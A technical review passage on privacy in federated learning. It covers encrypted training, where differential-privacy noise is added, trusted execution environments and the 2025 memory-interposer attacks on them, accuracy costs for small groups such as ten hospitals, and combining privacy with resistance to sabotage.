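1. One participant encrypts the starting weights and sends them to everyone.
2. Each participant computes a gradient from the encrypted weights and its own unencrypted data. The gradient comes out encrypted.
3. The participants add up their encrypted gradients, and one of them uses the total to update the encrypted weights.
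4. All participants together refresh the encrypted weights, which allow only a limited number of multiplications before they need refreshing.

Colluders can't read the summed gradients or even their own, because each party computes its gradients from encrypted weights. Sav and colleagues prove that a semi-honest coalition of up to N-1 parties learns nothing about the remaining party's data during training.

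The proof doesn't cover malicious colluders. A hospital can't see what a value is before helping to decrypt it, so colluders could send the hospital its own encrypted gradient and claim it is a prediction. Sav and colleagues suggest that adding proofs of correct computation could protect against malicious parties, though this would require more computation, and they leave it to future work.

Since refreshing needs every key share, one hospital's outage stops the training. This makes the method a poor fit for phones.

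### Running times

The training times below are for small networks on ordinary processors. Sav and colleagues extrapolated the two training times for photographs from the time a single training step took.

| Data | Parties | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults | 10 | about 9 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1.4 hours |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 175 hours |
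| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 50 | 1,404 hours |

The last figure is more than eight weeks. The 1.4 hours for handwritten digits covers 1,000 steps of 100 images each, or fewer than two passes through the data. Three parties needed 73.1 hours to train a somewhat larger network for 15 passes. FALCON, which uses three servers and requires two of them to be honest, completed the same training in 0.56 hours, about 130 times faster. Much of that gap probably comes from tolerating collusion by all but one party, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

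The tests used a simulated network with a delay of 0.17 milliseconds. Hospitals in different cities would wait longer for each refresh. Graphics processors could help, since earlier work on the same type of encryption reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Even so, fine-tuning a large language model this way looks infeasible at these speeds.

Capano and colleagues found a similar gap when clients outsource training to servers that work only on encrypted data. Outsourcing in this way can be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. Federated learning with encrypted updates was about ten times faster than outsourcing, but it reveals the model after every round.

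### Why the released model still needs noise

Encryption protects the honest participant only until somebody decrypts a result. Suppose ten hospitals finish training and decrypt the exact model. If they trained for only one round, nine of them can subtract their own updates to recover the tenth's. After 100 encrypted rounds they can't, because they don't know the models in between. But they know all the other data, so if they have narrowed the tenth hospital's data down to two candidates, they can train a model with each and see which comes closer to the decrypted one. Balle and colleagues' informed adversary worked from a finished model in the same way.

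Keeping the model encrypted and releasing only its predictions doesn't solve the problem, because the predictions can reveal the model. For example, if a model computes a risk score from age and blood pressure using two weights and a bias, three predictions give three equations, which is enough to work out the whole model. Sav and colleagues leave attacks on predictions outside their threat model, and suggest limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers. Each noisy answer uses up some of the privacy budget. If the group instead adds noise to the model once and then releases it, anyone can query it as often as they like without further loss of privacy.

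### Local noise compared with noise at release

Yıldırım and colleagues built their system around this second option. They assume that everyone is semi-honest and that all participants but one may collude, while the server stays outside the coalition. Their reason for trusting the server is that large, regulated organisations usually run it. They compare three ways to train:

- **Local noise:** Each selected participant adds noise with standard deviation σ to its model before sending it, and training continues from the noisy average. There is no encryption.
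- **Encrypted training with inspections:** The model stays encrypted. In chosen rounds, the server adds noise to a copy, and the participants decrypt the copy together to check progress. Training continues from the clean, encrypted version.
- **Encrypted training with one release:** The server adds noise only to the final model.

The server adds only as much noise as the average would contain under local noise, but this hides the honest participant better. With five participants per round, the honest one supplies a fifth of the average, so colluders who scale its part back up also scale up the noise. The scaled-up noise has a standard deviation of √5 · σ, about 2.2 times what they face under local noise.

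The experiments used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, and treated each writer as one participant. Each run had 100 participants and 500 rounds, with five participants selected per round. The attacker knew the data of 99 participants and had two candidate datasets for the last one. To infer which candidate was used, the attacker measured how well the visible models fitted one of them and compared the result with those from models trained on each candidate. The researchers prepared 20 such cases and trained 100 models for each candidate, for a total of 4,000 runs.

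| Noise σ | Method | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Local noise | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted, one release | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | Local noise | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| 0.07 | Encrypted, one release | 1.09 | 4.32 |

Lower is better in both columns. A loss of 2.37 means the model typically gave the correct character a probability of about 9%, compared with about 34% for a loss of 1.09. With local noise, each round starts from a model that already contains noise from earlier rounds, whereas encrypted training never builds on noisy weights.

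Much of the privacy gain seems to come from releasing less. At σ = 0.02, encrypted training with an inspection after every round had an estimated ε of 8.43, not far below the 9.13 for local noise. Releasing only the final model lowered the estimate to 6.02.

The researchers trained these models without encryption because 4,000 encrypted runs would have taken far too long. In a separate test, they simulated the rounding and approximation errors that encryption causes. The loss was slightly higher early on and almost the same later. They did not measure how long their system takes to run with real encryption.

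### Estimates of ε are not guarantees

These values of ε come from counting how often the attack was wrong, so they don't limit every possible attacker, as an ε of 4.32 from a proof would. The statistical method also tries to estimate how strong the attack is, but a better attack could still reveal more than the estimate suggests. Yıldırım and colleagues leave out the first 100 rounds because their attack wasn't strong enough in those rounds to give reliable estimates.

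A proof would need a limit on how much one participant can change the final model, and the paper's training procedures don't include clipping. Even with clipping, a small change in an early round can grow in later ones. Capano and colleagues consider this analysis infeasible for neural networks. They say that adding noise only to the trained model suits simple models such as linear regression.

At σ = 0.07 with five equal participants per round, the noise on each released weight has a standard deviation of roughly 0.031. By the formulas for Gaussian noise, proving ε = 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would require that changing the honest participant's data never moves the whole model by more than 0.031. Nothing in the training enforces this limit, which would allow each of the network's roughly 870,000 weights to change by only about 0.00003 if all of them moved equally.

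A group that wants a privacy proof can clip updates and add noise in every round while everything stays encrypted. The standard proof gives the same ε as if the colluders had seen every noisy total, so hiding the totals doesn't lower the proven ε. Clipping also takes a lot of computation, because participants can't read their own updates and have to compute the norms under encryption.

### If the server joins the coalition

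In an appendix, Yıldırım and colleagues consider a server that colludes with all participants but one. Because the server knows the noise it added, the coalition can subtract it and recover the exact model. The appendix says that the colluders can then subtract their own updates to get the honest participant's exact update. To do this, they also need the clean model from the previous round, because their own updates are encrypted too. Inspections in two consecutive rounds would give them both models. If the group releases only the final model, the coalition may not be able to isolate an update, but it can compare candidate datasets without interference from the noise.

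If only the selected participants supply encrypted noise, the colluders know all the noise in any round without the honest participant. They can remove it to recover the clean model, which still reflects what the honest participant contributed earlier. In the appendix, all K participants therefore send encrypted noise for every inspection, including those not selected for that round.

The colluders can still subtract every share except the honest participant's. Scaled to that participant's contribution, the remaining noise has a variance of Kₛσ²/K, where Kₛ is the number of participants per round, compared with Kₛσ² when the server is honest. With 100 participants and five per round, the standard deviation is a tenth of its value with an honest server. It is also about 4.5 times smaller than under local noise, though the colluders see fewer models than they would in that case. The appendix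 gives no estimate of ε for this case. Sampling the noise jointly inside a multi-party computation would avoid this reduction in noise, but would add the overhead described earlier.

### Several servers, one of them honest

Participants can also divide their trust among several servers run by different organisations. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) has each participant send encrypted pieces of its update to all the servers, which can read it only if they all collude. The servers can also apply rules such as Krum that resist sabotage. To save time, they do the slow comparisons on decrypted numbers disguised by a secret random factor. The system ran up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to 10 times faster than ELSA, another design with two servers.

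One honest server is enough to keep the individual updates secret, but the participants still receive the combined result. If that result is an exact average, nine colluding hospitals can subtract their own contributions to recover the tenth hospital's update, even if every server is honest.

The servers could add the noise instead. If each of three servers adds as much noise as a single trusted server would before they reveal the total, the colluders can't remove the honest server's noise, even if the other two servers help them. The total noise is then √3 (about 1.7) times as large as with one trusted server, however many participants there are. The hospitals only need three organisations that are unlikely to all collude with participants.

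*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) replaces the server with a randomly chosen committee of participants. Its aggregation step took about 46 seconds of processor time per round for 100,000 weights and 1,000 participants, far less than fully encrypted training takes. But the committee needs an honest majority, which no committee of three or more can have if nine of ten hospitals collude.

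### What protected hardware proves to a participant

The protected hardware that Takagi and Hasegawa use is a part of the processor called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. A program running there is often called an enclave. It can play the role of the honest server that adds the noise:

1. The enclave produces a report that contains a hash of its code and a signature. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
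2. The participant checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published code. This check is called remote attestation.
3. If both are correct, the participant agrees on a secret key with the enclave and sends its encrypted update.
4. The enclave adds up the updates, adds noise and releases only the noisy result.

If the hardware works as intended, the server's operator can't learn the noise even by colluding with the other n-1 participants. Takagi and Hasegawa note that participants also do less work than in multi-party computation. However, loading large encrypted models into an enclave can be slow.

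Attestation shows which program is running on which type of chip. Somebody still has to read the program and check that it clips and adds noise correctly. A valid attestation report also doesn't show that the enclave's records are up to date. An enclave loses its memory when it restarts, so it may save an encrypted copy of its records on the operator's disk, and the operator can later load an old copy. Takagi and Hasegawa's random audits by participants are meant to catch this substitution.

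Google already uses such hardware. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, describes verifying the server's privacy guarantees as a key challenge for existing systems and proposes TEEs as part of the answer. In 2025, Google began using TEEs in Gboard to find new words in more than 900 languages (InfoQ, 2025). Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says that outsiders can inspect all the server software that matters for privacy, and that the guarantees depend on the TEEs in chips from AMD, Intel and others working correctly.

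### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine this assumption. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers built it. The price for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks the secrecy of memory, while Battering RAM mainly lets an attacker tamper with it.

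*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, is the most serious because it works on newer servers. It exploits the chips' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. To sign a report, the chip's software repeatedly looks up entries in a table, and a secret number determines which ones. The attacker learns what each encrypted entry looks like, watches which ones the software reads and works out the secret number. From that number and the signature, he can calculate the signing key. He also needs control of the operating system, which a server's operator normally has.

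With that key, the attacker can sign a report for a program that runs without any protection. A participant would see a valid signature and the expected hash, and send its update to a program the operator can read. The coalition would then need neither subtraction nor the other n-1 participants. Chuang and colleagues took keys from fully updated Intel machines. They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors while running the work unprotected. On AMD's latest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

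The manufacturers don't plan to fix this on current chips. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how the chips encrypt memory.

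How much this matters for an N-1 attack depends on who has physical access to the server. If nine hospitals collude but an independent cloud company runs the server, they would have to get into its data centre or trick the tenth hospital into accepting a report from a machine of their own. If one of the nine hosts the server, it already has everything it needs except the interposer. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from specific processors known to be in one, but the tenth hospital still has to trust whoever guards that location.

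## What the protection costs in accuracy

The noise that hides one hospital's update also distorts what the model learns from the others. How much accuracy the model loses depends mainly on the number of participants.

With central noise, a party outside the coalition adds noise of standard deviation zC to the sum of the updates. Dividing by n leaves noise of zC/n on every weight of the average. Noise drawn jointly inside an encrypted computation has the same effect. With full local noise, the noise in the sum is √n times as large, so the average has zC/√n. For z = 10:

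| Participants | Central noise in the average | Local noise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | C | 3.2C |
| 100 | 0.1C | C |
| 1,000 | 0.01C | 0.32C |
| 10,000 | 0.001C | 0.1C |

Local noise would require 100 million participants to reach a noise level of 0.001C, which central noise achieves with 10,000. Because of this loss of accuracy, Boenisch and colleagues expect few operators to deploy local noise.

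### Model size, rounds and clipping

A clipped update has a norm of at most C however many weights the model has, but the noise affects every weight separately. With d weights, the noise in one round has a norm of about √d · zC/n. With ten participants, a million weights and z = 10, the noise norm is about 1,000 times the largest possible norm of the average update.

Training can tolerate some of this because the noise points in a new direction each round, while the updates may keep pointing the same way. After T rounds, the updates can have moved the model by at most TC, and the noise by about √(dT) · zC/n. But more rounds also need more noise per round. Keeping the total privacy loss at ρ requires z = √(T/(2ρ)), and the number of rounds then cancels out:

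total noise / largest possible total update = √d / (n√(2ρ))

At ρ = 0.5, or ε of about 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the ratio of the central noise's length to that of the longest possible update is √d/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of participants. The noise is therefore shorter than the longest possible update only if the model has fewer than n² weights. With local noise, the limit is n weights. For ten hospitals that join every round, the limit is about 100 weights with central noise, or ten with local noise.

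This is only a rough guide. Real updates are often shorter than C and don't all point in the same direction, which increases the loss of accuracy, but noise on weights that hardly affect the predictions barely reduces it.

The clipping bound, C, also affects accuracy. If typical updates have a norm of 0.3 and the project sets C = 4, it adds 13 times as much noise as it needs. If it sets C = 0.01, it discards most of every update. In tests by Capano and colleagues on handwritten digits, bounds of 0.3 and 0.5 worked best, while 4 and 0.01 both reduced accuracy by about 65 percentage points. Choosing the bound gets harder as the noise grows. With enough noise to withstand 99 colluders out of 100 participants, using 0.5 instead of 0.3 reduced accuracy by 17 points.

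Participants can recover some accuracy by taking more local training steps between rounds, since noise is added only when they send an update. After 100 rounds at ε = 1, the model reached 87% accuracy with five local steps per round, but about 60% with one. Even after 1,000 rounds, training with one step per round reached only 81%.

### Accuracy with 100 participants per round

Capano and colleagues compared the main types of noise on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They divided each dataset among 1,000 simulated participants and selected 100 per round. Without privacy noise, federated training reached 92.3% accuracy on digits and 85.4% on clothing, compared with 10% for random guessing.

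| Type of noise | Digits, ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | Clothing, ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled jointly | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| Shares, half collude | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% | 69.5% | 79.9% | 82.3% |
| Shares, all but one collude | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% | 13.1% | 31.4% | 59.2% |
| Local | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.7% |

Jointly sampled noise lowers accuracy on digits by about five points at ε = 1. Making the noise shares large enough to withstand 50 colluders lowers it by another seven. If the shares are sized for 99 colluders, the model is barely better than guessing.

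The rough guide from the previous section fits these results fairly well. The network has about 90,000 weights, and the noise multiplier listed for ε = 1 is 1.18. Over 100 rounds, the joint noise adds up to about a third of the longest possible total update. If each participant's share of the noise is made large enough to allow for 99 colluders, the total noise is ten times as large, or about three and a half times that update.

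The last two rows should be nearly equal, because by the paper's formula, a noise share that allows for 99 colluders has the same variance as local noise. But local noise does much better on digits at ε = 1 and slightly worse at ε = 8. Differences in the training settings or in the privacy calculation are a more likely cause than the type of noise.

Capano and colleagues also don't state whether these figures are for protecting one image or a participant's whole dataset of 60 images. Participants sent only the total change after several local steps, which suggests that the protection covers the whole dataset. However, the timings in the same evaluation include clipping the gradient of each example, which suggests that it covers single images. If it covers only single images, protecting a participant's whole dataset would reduce accuracy more than the table shows.

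Even if the unit of privacy is a whole participant, the stated values of ε are too low for an N-1 attack because they include the benefit of random selection, which disappears when colluders know who took part. A participant joins about ten of the 100 rounds. With a noise multiplier of 1.18, ten rounds give a ρ of about 3.6, so the stated ε = 1 becomes about 16.

### Keyboard models trained on millions of phones

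Google's keyboard models show that client-level privacy can work well with enough participants. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports more than 30 Gboard models with formal privacy guarantees, in at least seven languages and 15 countries. Their ε ranges from 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In live tests, these models either did better than older non-neural models or did about as well as earlier models trained without differential privacy.

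The strongest guarantee, ε = 0.994, came from a Portuguese model trained in Brazil. More than 12,000 phones took part in each round, compared with the more typical 6,500, and no phone could join more than two of the 2,000 rounds. Spain has fewer users, so the Spanish model trained there started at ε = 8.9. Better training practices lowered this to 5.37, and a newer way of linking the noise between rounds lowered it to 3.42 without adding phones. Xu and Zhang describe ε = 10 as reasonable, although it allows one phone's data to make a result about 22,000 times as likely in the worst case.

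In these systems, the server adds the noise, so a phone user has to trust Google not to reveal it. This is also true of the two models that used secure aggregation, one for Spanish in Spain and one for English in the United States.

The newer system described by Daly and colleagues moves that trust to protected hardware from AMD and Intel. An English model trained this way had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use. By the conversion formula used earlier, ε was about 4.7 instead of 8.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast and corrected suggestions about as often with either model. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

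Much of this improvement comes from better scheduling. In the old system, devices had to be available at the right moment, and some joined far more often than others. Over 5,000 rounds, one device could take part up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. The new system collects encrypted data from 11.8 million devices, then divides it into groups of 6,500. It can run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any device's data, so no device takes part more than three times. For a privacy target of ρ = 0.232, this reduces the noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16.

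Using anyone's data a fourth time would require a sudden increase in noise, so Daly and colleagues recommend stopping just before then. With 11.8 million uploads, that point comes after about 5,400 rounds.

These values of ρ already allow for an attacker who knows which uploads each round uses, because the operator can see this. The guarantee should therefore hold even if the owners of all the other phones collude, as long as the hardware keeps the noise secret. The largest model trained in the new system so far has ten million weights, which is tiny for a language model.

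### When there are only ten participants

With the same noise multiplier, an average over ten hospitals has 650 times as much noise as an average over 6,500 phones. Melis and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018, when they tried client-level privacy as a defence against their own attacks and the model failed to converge. They wrote that they knew of no client-level method that could train an accurate model with few participants.

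Small groups have since gained better ways to produce the noise, such as drawing it jointly. Even with these methods, ten hospitals only reach the middle column of the first table, where the noise on each weight is still as large as the clipping bound.

A recent proof suggests that cleverer algorithms can't remove the rest of the problem in general. Xiang and colleagues show that when participants have different data, any method with client-level privacy must, in the worst case, have a squared error of at least the order of

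d · G² · log(1/δ) / (ε²n²)

Here G measures how much the participants' gradients differ from one another. The bound applies when ε is below 1, and it covers central noise, so using a trusted server doesn't avoid it. Increasing the number of participants from 10 to 10,000 reduces the bound by a factor of a million.

The number of records per participant doesn't appear in the formula. In the worst case, a hospital might hold a million copies of the same scan, and the group would learn no more from them than from a single record. Recruiting more hospitals therefore improves accuracy, but collecting more scans at each of the ten hospitals may not.

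According to the formula, a small group can also compensate for its size by training fewer weights, for example by starting from a model trained on public data and adjusting only the last layer. Gboard's models are first trained on public text in many languages, although Gboard has far more participants. For ten hospitals, a final layer with 99 inputs and one bias would just meet the limit of 100 weights, but even a small LoRA adapter usually has thousands.

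A group whose members have similar data can also reduce the noise by clipping each update's distance from the previous noisy average instead of its length. If the hospitals' updates are mostly similar, this distance is small, so the bound C can be small too. The previous average is already public, so using it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Hospitals with unusual patients would lose the most from this kind of clipping, and their data may be what the others hoped to learn from.

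The remaining option is to accept a larger ε. For ten hospitals and a model with a million weights, reducing the noise to the length of the longest possible total update would require ρ = 5,000, a value too large to provide meaningful protection.

### Protecting patients instead of hospitals

Hospitals and banks that mainly want to protect individual patients or customers can use record-level privacy, which doesn't require trust in anyone outside the institution. Andrew Lowy and Meisam Razaviyayn studied this guarantee under the name inter-silo record-level differential privacy, where a silo is an institution. It requires everything a hospital sends during training to look almost the same if one of its records is changed.

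In each round, the hospital does the following:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each patient and clips it to a norm of at most C.
2. It averages the gradients of its m patients. One patient can change this average by at most C/m if the alternative is a gradient of zero.
3. It adds noise of standard deviation zC/m to the average and sends the result.

The hospital adds all the noise itself before it sends anything. Even if the server and the other n-1 hospitals subtract their own updates, they get only the hospital's noisy average. With z = 10 and 100 rounds, each patient again has ρ = 0.5.

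The loss of accuracy is much smaller because the noise shrinks as the number of patients grows. If n = 10 hospitals have m = 5,000 patients each, the noise in their combined average is zC/(m√n), or about 0.0006C at z = 10. Local noise that hid a whole hospital's data would be 3.2C, which is 5,000 times as large. Lowy and Razaviyayn proved limits on the error for convex problems such as logistic regression, and the part caused by privacy is also inversely proportional to m√n.

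A small clinic with 50 patients has to add 100 times as much noise as a hospital with 5,000, and in a plain average the clinic's noise would far exceed everyone else's. Weighting each update by the number of patients solves this, since the clinic's noise then counts for no more than a large hospital's. Colluders who lie about how many patients they have can distort the model, but they can't remove noise from an update that the honest hospital has already protected.

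A simulation by Capano and colleagues gives some idea of how accurate a model can be with so much noise when the noise protects single records. They pooled 814,255 handwritten characters for training by 100 servers, clipped the gradient of each image, and had every server add a noise share. At ε = 1, accuracy stayed roughly the same until the shares allowed for 90 colluding servers, and fell by about 10% when they allowed for 99. In the federated test on digits, planning for 99 colluders instead of none lowered accuracy by 72 points. The two tests used different data and models, so their results are only loosely comparable.

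Record-level privacy doesn't hide what a hospital's patients have in common. In the example with ρ = 0.5, one patient shifts the combined messages from all 100 rounds by at most one standard deviation, but 500 patients with the same disease could shift them by up to 500 standard deviations. Even if 99% of that shift cancelled out, the remaining five standard deviations would be easy to detect.

If a patient has several scans, the hospital also has to combine them into one gradient before clipping. Capano and colleagues found that only 27% of the systems they surveyed protect everything one user contributes.

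Some researchers try to preserve accuracy by adding noise to only part of the model. In *LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026), each participant adds noise only to layers whose weights have a large norm, and adjusts the amount to how much private information each layer seems to hold. On small photographs, accuracy was 25% and 6% higher than with two recent methods at the same ε. The paper includes a proof of record-level privacy, but the layers without noise still depend on the training data. A coalition that isolates one participant's update would receive those layers exactly, so a hospital shouldn't rely on the stated ε for protection against an N-1 attack.

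### Combining privacy with resistance to sabotage

Privacy noise doesn't stop a malicious participant from sending updates that ruin the model. Defending against sabotage usually means looking for updates that differ from the rest, while client-level privacy is meant to hide those differences. Using both protections lowers accuracy more than using either alone.

Xiang and colleagues combine the two with a trusted server and a trimmed mean. For each weight, the server discards the f highest and f lowest submitted values, where f is the number of saboteurs it plans for. It then averages the rest and adds noise to the result. With 1,000 participants and f = 250, only 500 values remain, so each counts twice as much as in a plain average. The noise must therefore be about twice as large, or 2.2 times by the paper's formula. With f = 450, the factor would be about 13.

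The server also blends every update with the previous noisy result before sorting. If the old result makes up 90% of the blend, one participant's new update has a tenth of its usual influence, so the server can add a tenth as much noise in that round. But the model responds more slowly to new updates. Xiang and colleagues show that without this step, the upper bound on error in their analysis of problems like neural network training grows with the number of rounds instead of leveling off.

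The tests used the same two image sets as Capano and colleagues, with 1,000 participants, 250 of them malicious. Each participant had images from only two of the ten classes, which makes honest updates look unusual too. Under client-level privacy, the trimmed mean was consistently the most accurate method across four kinds of sabotage. The median and a related rule failed to produce a useful model because they need much more noise than an average does.

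A trusted server makes a large difference to accuracy. Ignoring constants, 250 saboteurs out of 1,000 increase the privacy part of this method's error limit by a quarter. In an earlier method, where participants add correlated noise because they don't trust the server, the same saboteurs multiply it by about 250. These are worst-case limits, but the earlier method also did worse in the tests.

Although the privacy theorem assumes an honest majority, the noise it prescribes is enough for any number of colluders, as long as the server is honest. Suppose the honest participant raises one of its values by 1 while everyone else's stay the same. In the sorted list, the value at each position either rises or stays the same, and the increases add up to exactly 1. The middle n − 2f values therefore rise by at most 1 in total, so their average rises by at most 1/(n − 2f). This bound holds whatever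 the other participants submit, even if they all collude, and the paper's noise is always large enough to cover it.

The accuracy results don't extend in the same way, because 999 saboteurs can make the model useless under any of these rules. If ten hospitals trim the two highest and two lowest values, six remain, so the noise has to be about 1.7 times as large as for a plain average, and the plain average was already too noisy for most models.
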